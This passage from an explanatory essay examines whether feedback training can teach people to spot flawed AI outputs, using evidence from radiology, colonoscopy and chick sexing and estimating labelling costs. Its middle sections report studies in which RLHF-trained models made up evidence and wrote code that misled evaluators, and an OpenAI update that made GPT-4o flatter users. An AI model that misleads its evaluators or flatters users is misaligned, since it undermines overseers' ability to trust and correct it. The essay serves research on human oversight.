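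When another 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, the model's record made no difference. They adopted its final answer 88% to 90% of the time in all three groups.

In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students the model persuaded to abandon the right answer.

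| | Model right in the first four conversations | Model wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from an assistant with a bad record, but it seems to have made them easier to mislead when the assistant had a good record. In that case, 67% gave in with feedback and 38% without it. Each group had roughly 40 to 60 students, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Most overseers work with systems that are usually right, so practice on a typical sample of outputs might mainly teach them to approve everything. A training set would need a much higher share of flawed outputs than overseers see at work, like the sets of mammograms that trainees practise on.

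The experiment doesn't show that longer training would fail, because four corrected answers to four unrelated questions gave students little chance to learn what a bad argument looks like. Czech readers in the experiment by Milička and colleagues had 17 corrected pairs from which to learn to recognise AI text.

### If someone has the answers, why train a person?

Feedback training needs outcome labels, so an organisation that has none can't train people this way. An organisation with plenty of labels for some kind of work seems to have no need to train people, because it can train a classifier on the labels instead. Often it can also check new outputs directly with whatever produced the labels, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Machines can do this for every output without getting tired.

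Mammography is a good example of the first case. Biopsies and years of follow-up have produced labels for huge numbers of mammograms, and companies have used these labelled scans to build software. The developers of the system in Sweden's MASAI trial trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women. In one randomly chosen group, the AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

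| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Chance could explain the difference in interval cancers, but the trial showed that AI didn't make them substantially more common. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how well the software would have done alone.

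*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared software with 17 radiologists in Singapore on mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The software alone had an AUC of 0.93. The four consultants averaged 0.90, a difference that could be due to chance, but the 13 trainees were clearly worse, at 0.84 to 0.85. Labels that could have been used to train people had already produced software about as accurate as a consultant.

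The dilemma doesn't hold in every case, though. Some organisations will have enough labels to train a person but too few to build a system like MASAI's. Others can make their own labels by planting errors, as Dong and colleagues did, although natural errors may look different. European law also requires people to oversee high-risk systems whether or not a machine could do the checking, so the skill of those people matters.

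### What could a person add?

People might catch errors that an AI system shares with its automatic checker. The two may have the same blind spots if they learned from similar data. In mammography, radiologists' first impressions seemed to add something to a cancer-detection program in the small experiment by Gandomkar and colleagues. But in the Singapore study, trainees who could see the software's scores had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88, lower than if they had just copied the scores.

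Human checkers can also behave like a weak automatic checker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students with programming experience had up to ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests, and typically wrote two or three simple ones. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether the program passed the two easiest tests in an official set (0.59) than with whether it passed the full set (0.49). Software could have run those two easy tests almost instantly. To find out whether people catch faults that an automatic checker misses, researchers could give overseers only outputs that the checker had passed, and see whether they rejected those that later proved faulty more often than the rest.

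Another reply is that skill might carry over from work that someone can check to work that nobody can. An overseer could practise on code that comes with tests, then judge code that doesn't. This would work only if flaws looked much the same in both kinds of code. They may not, because people write thorough tests mostly for well-defined problems. If the flaws do differ, the training would be what Hogarth calls a wicked environment.

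Results from the students who talked to GPT-4.5 give some reason to doubt that feedback could train overseers to spot flawed outputs. In their first conversations, about questions they had felt sure of, the students adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.8. On questions they were unsure of, they could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that students knew too little about those questions to notice what was false. Overseers would have the same trouble with AI work that goes beyond their own knowledge. However, the students had received almost no training, so a skill learned over hundreds of examples might still carry over.

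The most convincing reply is that hunches too unreliable to act on can still help decide which outputs to check thoroughly. Suppose an overseer as good as Dong and colleagues' raters reads 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are flawed. The overseer will object to about 9 flawed outputs and 98 sound ones. A thorough check of those 107 will find the 9 flawed outputs, about four times as many as a check of 107 chosen at random would find. The other 11 flawed outputs will still get through, and someone has to read all 1,000.

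OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which some expert testers noticed something that the measurements missed. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, withdrew it within days, and concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers. This is a single case that people remember because the hunch proved right, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had a bad feeling about a model that turned out to be fine.

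An overseer also needs to know how much to trust a hunch, and right-or-wrong feedback may not teach this. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that the cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 pictures, learning the right answer after each one. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. They then practised with predictions from a highly accurate AI system before judging new pictures alone. Only those who had seen the system give cautious probabilities, rather than confident ones or plain yes-or-no predictions, became noticeably less overconfident. Overconfident hunches can still help an overseer decide which outputs to check first, but they are a poor guide to when to stop checking.

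### Flaws that don't show on the surface

Chick sexers look for a visible bead, but a flaw in reasoning often can't be seen. A report that mistakes a cause for an effect may look just like a sound one, so the overseer has to follow the argument to find the mistake. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating language models' answers, found that they often skimmed or looked for keywords instead. They trusted fluent, well-organised answers, and tended to fill in gaps and explain away contradictions for the model. They also had difficulty detecting logical contradictions.

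Feedback might at least teach overseers that fluency is a poor sign of correctness, as it corrected Czech readers' false belief about readability, but overseers would still lack a good cue. Training seems most promising for flaws that recur and leave some visible sign in the text, such as invented quotations. To spot other flaws, overseers need time and knowledge of the subject, which a quick impression is unlikely to replace.

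### A new model every few months

Chick sexers can use the same cues for 50 years, but AI systems change much faster. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, and had retired GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and colleagues published their results. The signs of a faulty output may change with the model, as the signs of machine-made text do. An overseer trained on last year's outputs might keep looking for errors that the new model no longer makes.

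How serious this is depends on how quickly someone can label new outputs. Software tests can label thousands of programs in a day, so a trainer could prepare a new practice set soon after each model update. Errors in a research report may take months to discover. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the labels would describe the mistakes of a system no longer in use.

### When developers train a model on human verdicts

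Unlike a chick, an AI model can change in response to the people who judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters reject outputs because of some telltale sign of an error, this training can remove the sign without fixing the error.

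Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by comparing models before and after such training. In one task, the models answered questions about a long story, and evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. In the other, the models wrote programs. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
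|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted human preferences between chatbots' answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more correct. When answering questions, the models sometimes made up evidence for a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

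*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the size of the effect. The original code had cut the stories very short during training, and in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from what remained. The second model, which supplied the ratings, never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general human preferences, a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

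Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming result is also harder to dismiss, since the code cut short only about a third of the problems. But a model that has no way to be right will learn to be persuasive, so the figures for the questions are weak evidence about ordinary training.

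Both sides accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it believes this probably contributed to the model's flattery. A developer who trains overseers would therefore be wise to keep at least some of their verdicts out of the model's training. If the overseers began to miss errors they used to catch, the developer would know that the cues they relied on were disappearing.

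### Can people lose the skill by relying on AI?

Overseers might also lose their ability to judge for themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it.

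Critics offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials to establish whether the effect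 was real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
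|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but don't rule out a smaller one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years and found no decline either, though the team included developers of the AI system. Overall, a loss of skill is plausible but unproven.

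The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using the AI. But once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, the doctors were no better after months of using it than before, so seeing it point out polyps had apparently taught them little. The AI marked each polyp on the screen as they worked, so they often saw the answer before making their own judgement. Software for overseers could instead require them to give their verdict before seeing the automatic checker's, as Gibson's more successful trainees had to name each plane before hearing the answer. Ordinary work would then also serve as feedback training wherever the right answer later became available.

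## How much labelled data would such training need?

Training an overseer by feedback might take a few dozen to several thousand labelled outputs, depending mostly on how visible the flaws are. Finding the flawed examples is likely to take far more work than the training. If an AI system gets 2% of its outputs wrong, someone has to check about 25,000 of them to find 500 flawed ones.

Nobody has measured what overseers need, so the only guide is what people have needed for other tasks.

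| Task | Judgements with feedback, per person | Labelled examples in the collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling AI text from human text | 17 pairs | At least 17 pairs | About 10 points more accurate than people without feedback |
| Telling AI pictures from real ones | 10 | 10 | No detectable gain |
| Appendicitis on CT, with an arrow in the feedback | 800 | 160 | d′ of 1.18 on new images |
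| Visible breast cancers | About 1,190 (roughly 600 breasts) | About 1,200 | Everyone who stayed reached a d′ of 1.35 |
| Mammograms, many with no visible cancer | 6,480 | 5,668 | d′ up by 0.10, then lost within ten days |
| Sexing chicks | Perhaps 200,000 | Perhaps 200,000 | 95% accuracy |

Trainee chick sexers need roughly 200,000 birds at most to reach 95% accuracy. Retired sexers recalled taking 2.4 months to reach that level, and a working sexer handles about a million birds a year. Trainees are slower, so they would have seen fewer than 200,000 in that time.

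These results should not be combined into one learning curve. Hegdé trained people until they reached a target, while Raat and colleagues stopped after nine sessions however well people were doing. The Czech result is a difference between two groups, and the sexers estimated their own accuracy decades later. The learners also started at different levels and got different amounts of help. The number of examples doesn't even predict which group learned more, since Raat and colleagues' trainees judged five times as many mammograms as Hegdé's and learned far less.

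### Learning curves for reading X-rays

Within a single task, a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of cases practised, is more informative. For X-rays, the curve is usually noisy at first, while the learner works out what counts as a finding, then climbs steeply and gradually flattens. Trainee doctors who read 234 X-rays of children's ankles, and saw the answer and a radiologist's report after each one, learned fastest between about the 20th and 50th cases and were still improving slowly at the end. The average curve doesn't show that some people stall and others start out proficient.

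In *A Performance-Based Competency Assessment of Pediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation Among Practicing Physicians* (2024), 240 doctors practised on children's chest X-rays, aiming to get 85% of both the normal and the abnormal ones right. That standard is equivalent to a d′ of about 2.1. Over their first 50 cases, the doctors had a d′ of about 1.0. They needed a median of 102 cases to reach the standard, with a range of 54 to 431.

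These figures may leave out some people who never reached the standard. The doctors completed an average of 237 cases each, but if everyone had stopped on reaching the standard, the average could have been at most 195, given the published quartiles. Some doctors must have carried on after reaching the standard or failed to reach it.

In *Optimizing Radiology Resident Competency in Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation*, Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 100 radiology trainees look for fractures and dislocations in six regions of the body. They report that 77.5% of the trainees met the standard in at least one region, after a median of 173 cases. Since 77.5% of 100 people isn't a whole number, the percentage may refer to attempts at a region. The trainees' hit rate rose by about 15 percentage points between their first 25 cases and their last 25. The 173 cases took a median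 of 41.5 minutes, or about 14 seconds each.

One or two hundred cases is encouragingly few, but the trainees were doctors who already knew what a fracture or pneumonia looks like. An overseer without that background might be more like Hegdé's beginners.

### Normal cases and the criterion

The mix of cases affects what people learn. Normal X-rays are often no easier to read than abnormal ones. Among the hardest 30% of the children's chest X-rays in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), 39% were normal. The paper points out that teaching collections consist mostly of abnormal cases, which implies that normal ones are easier.

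van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, tested the effect of the mix on 103 medical students. Each student practised on 20 chest X-rays and learned the right answer after each. For some students 30% of the X-rays were normal, and for others 70%. Everyone then took the same test without feedback, in which 12 of the 20 X-rays were normal. The table combines the published groups, and adds d′ and the criterion, c.

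| Normal X-rays in practice | Abnormal X-rays caught | Normal X-rays cleared | d′ | c (lower means readier to say "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 56% | 2.0 | −0.87 |
| 70% | 89% | 70% | 1.8 | −0.37 |

The d′ values are rough, because the test had only eight abnormal X-rays and many students caught them all. The main change was in the criterion, and a small difference in practice produced it. The two practice sets differed in just eight X-rays, and nobody told the students how many were normal. According to van Geel and colleagues, Pusic and colleagues had already found the same trade-off in emergency doctors, so it isn't limited to complete beginners.

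### What the rules require of mammogram readers

Regulators also set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require a doctor to read at least 240 mammographic examinations under supervision within six months before reading them independently. After that, the minimum is 960 every two years, or 480 a year. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) contrasts this with Europe's 5,000 a year, which Britain's screening programme also uses. Most countries require between 2,000 and 5,000, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, which says a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy.

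These figures count examinations read, and few of those readings come with a reliable answer. At a rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 women, someone who reads 480 examinations a year will see two or three cancers, and someone who reads 5,000 will see about 25. If the 240 qualifying examinations all came from ordinary screening, about 30% of new readers would qualify without seeing a cancer. In practice, some of those examinations will come from women with symptoms, who are more likely to have cancer. An organisation that copied the American rule and required its overseers only to review 240 outputs could easily certify someone who had seen hardly any flaws.

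### A budget for overseers

Suppose a system gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a thorough check takes half an hour, and the check always gives the right answer. Suppose also that overseers need 500 flawed examples to learn from. That last number is a guess, though it's close to the 600 or so images of cancer that Hegdé's average trainee judged. The average number of outputs that someone has to check is then:

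outputs to check = flawed examples needed ÷ flaw rate

If 2% of outputs are flawed, finding 500 flawed examples would mean checking 500 ÷ 0.02 = 25,000 outputs. At half an hour each, that would take 12,500 hours, or almost eight years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. The same work would produce 24,500 sound examples, many more than the training could use.

The trainer then needs fresh examples to find out whether the training worked. For a detection rate h, measured to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the number of flawed examples is:

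n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) ÷ m²

If an overseer catches about 80% of flaws and the trainer wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, the trainer needs about 246 flawed outputs (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025). Finding them means checking another 12,300 outputs, which takes 6,150 hours.

| Flaw rate | Outputs checked to find 500 flaws for training | Outputs checked to find 246 flaws for testing | Total hours |
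|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,500 | 1,230 | 1,865 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,460 | 3,730 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 4,920 | 7,460 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 12,300 | 18,650 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 24,600 | 37,300 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 246,000 | 373,000 |

Halving the flaw rate doubles the cost, so the training gets more expensive as AI systems get more reliable.

The guess of 500 matters just as much. If the flaws were as easy to learn as fractures are for doctors, 100 flawed examples might be enough, and finding them would take 2,500 hours at a flaw rate of 2%. If the flaws were as faint as the signs Raat and colleagues tried to teach, training might need as many examples as the 4,110 abnormal images in their collection. Finding that many flawed outputs at the same rate would take over 100,000 hours.

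By comparison, the trainee needs little time. Judging 500 flawed and 500 sound outputs at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Testing at the natural flaw rate is impractical, because an overseer would have to judge 12,300 outputs to see 246 flawed ones. A test with 246 flawed outputs and 984 sound ones is a tenth as long, but it makes flaws ten times as common as they are at work. Hardy, Flintham and Lewis (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, describe the same criticism of tests for people who read X-rays. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, a score of 80% on the short test probably overstates the share of flaws the overseer will catch at work.

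### Cheaper ways to find flaws

The quickest way for a trainer to get a flawed example is to make one, since changing a figure or inventing a quotation takes only a few minutes. But planted flaws may differ from the model's own mistakes. An altered total might contradict a sentence further down the page, whereas a genuine mistake would have carried through the whole report. Trainees could therefore learn to spot planted flaws very well without getting better at spotting the model's. To rule this out, the trainer still needs a test made up of natural flaws, so planting saves at most the 12,500 hours for the training set and none of the 6,150 for the test.

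A trainer can also collect real flaws that users have reported and mix them back into the regular work, much as Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a hospital's caseload. These flaws occurred naturally, but because users noticed all of them, the collection will have too few of the kind that people miss.

Checking takes almost no time for tasks that can be checked automatically, such as code with a good set of tests. A computer can run 25,000 programs overnight. But the training then covers only tasks with automatic checks, and overseers are needed most for tasks without them. There is little reason to expect a skill learned on code to carry over to a market analysis.

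Another approach is to have an overseer skim the outputs, then thoroughly check only those most likely to be flawed. If 2% of all outputs are flawed and the overseer is as good at picking them out as Dong and colleagues' raters, about 8% of the selected outputs will be flawed. Finding 500 flaws then takes about 6,100 thorough checks instead of 25,000. But because the overseer misses more than half of the flaws, selecting those 6,100 outputs means skimming roughly 57,000. The skims and thorough checks together take about 7,800 hours if each skim takes five minutes, but the approach saves no time if each skim takes ten.

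An automatic warning sign, such as two runs of the model giving different answers, would save the overseer the work of skimming. But the selection would still leave out every flaw that the overseer or the warning sign misses, which is the larger problem. Trainees would practise on the flaws that are already easiest to find and never learn about the others. The test set also has to come from a random sample, because a detection rate measured on selected flaws doesn't show how often trainees catch the ones left out.

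Trainers could also explain the known flaws before practice begins. In van Geel and colleagues' experiment, all participants watched a 23-minute lecture, either before or after practising. Those who watched it first correctly identified about 66% of the normal X-rays on the test, against 59% for those who practised first, and caught just as many abnormal ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Explaining the flaws takes very little effort once someone knows what they look like, though nobody has measured how many labelled examples it saves.

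### Getting more out of each label

Many people can train on the same labels. The 434 children's chest X-rays received 56,833 judgements, or about 131 per image, and the 1,609 X-rays of bones and joints received 48,166. The 18,650 hours in the budget come to 187 hours per overseer if 100 overseers share the labels, but 3,730 if only five do, so reuse mostly helps large organisations whose overseers all check the same kind of output.

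Repeating an example is less useful if the trainee remembers it. This seems to be a minor problem with mammograms. Raat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked at 72 mammograms and immediately afterwards tried to recognise the ones they had seen. Radiologists scored a d′ of only 0.86 and other people 0.36, where 0 is chance. A report about a particular company's sales is presumably much easier to remember.

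Pooling several overseers' judgements reduces the skill that each of them needs. Four overseers who each have a d′ of 1.1 would reach a joint d′ of 2.2 if their errors were independent, which is better than the doctors' standard for chest X-rays. If k equally good overseers make errors with a correlation of r, the formula is:

pooled d′ = d′ × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the same four overseers reach only 1.4, and adding more overseers would not raise that above 1.6. People who trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes. Four five-minute readings also take 20 minutes in total, not much less than the thorough check they are supposed to replace.

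### Correcting for too many flaws in training

All these savings come from showing trainees far more flaws than they will meet at work, which shifts their criterion for calling an output flawed. Suppose overseers behaved like van Geel and colleagues' students and checked 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed. Those who had practised mostly on flawed examples would catch about 19 flaws and wrongly object to 431 sound outputs, compared with about 18 and 299 for those who had practised mostly on sound examples. The first group would catch about one more flaw, but someone would have to deal with 132 more mistaken objections.

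Switching to a realistic mix would make learning very slow, because at a flaw rate of 2% a trainee would see only one flaw in every 50 examples. Training on a rich mix and finishing with a stretch at the natural rate might work. That stretch would need no extra labelling, because the labelling already budgeted for produces thousands of sound outputs. Overseers could also rate how suspicious each output looks, as Raat and colleagues' trainees did, and the organisation could choose the rating at which an output gets a thorough check. If people's use of the scale shifted, this would still affect which outputs were checked, but the organisation could correct for it by moving the cut-off. Nobody has tried either method on overseers.

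### Wrong labels and new models

The budget assumed that a thorough check is always right. If checkers instead found 90% of the flaws and wrongly rejected 1% of the sound outputs, which would still be impressive, they would correctly label 450 of the 500 flawed outputs among 25,000. They would also label 245 sound outputs as flawed, so 35% of the examples marked "flawed" would be sound, and trainees would learn to reject good work.

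Labelling mistakes like these also distort the test. An overseer who catches 80% of real flaws and objects to 10% of sound outputs would appear to catch only about 55%. Checking the 695 "flawed" examples a second time takes only about 350 hours and should remove most of those that are actually sound, provided that the second checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The 50 flaws that the checkers missed are harder to find, because they are scattered among more than 24,000 outputs marked "sound". They do little harm to the training there, but they are probably the subtlest flaws, so a test that leaves them out will make overseers look better than they are.

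Skills also need upkeep. In a trial reported in *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019), medical trainees practised on 80 elbow X-rays. Those who had no further tests for a year lost about 8% compared with the others, who judged 20 X-rays every two months and lost nothing. Feedback on these refresher tests made no detectable difference, although each group had only 20 to 22 people. If the same holds for overseers, they might be able to maintain their skill without new labels.

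New models may make different mistakes, and five full rounds of labelling in a year to keep up with them would take over 93,000 hours. Doctors face a milder form of this problem when clinics adopt a new type of mammography. American rules require them to have eight hours of training in it before they read such images independently, but don't require a test of whether they can still find cancers. It would make more sense to give overseers a small test first. Measuring an 80% detection rate to within 10 points takes about 62 flawed outputs, which means 3,100 checks and 1,550 hours at a flaw rate of 2%. The organisation would then label a new training set only if the overseers had got clearly worse.

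Even a single round saves time overall only if the system produces many outputs. Suppose a trained overseer reads an output in five minutes, catches 80% of flaws and objects to 10% of sound outputs, and each objection leads to a half-hour check. Review then averages 8.4 minutes per output instead of 30. The organisation would have to process about 52,000 further outputs to recover the 18,650 hours it spent on labels, and a fifth of the flaws would still get through. If the developer is likely to replace the model before then, the organisation would do better to spend those hours checking its outputs thoroughly.
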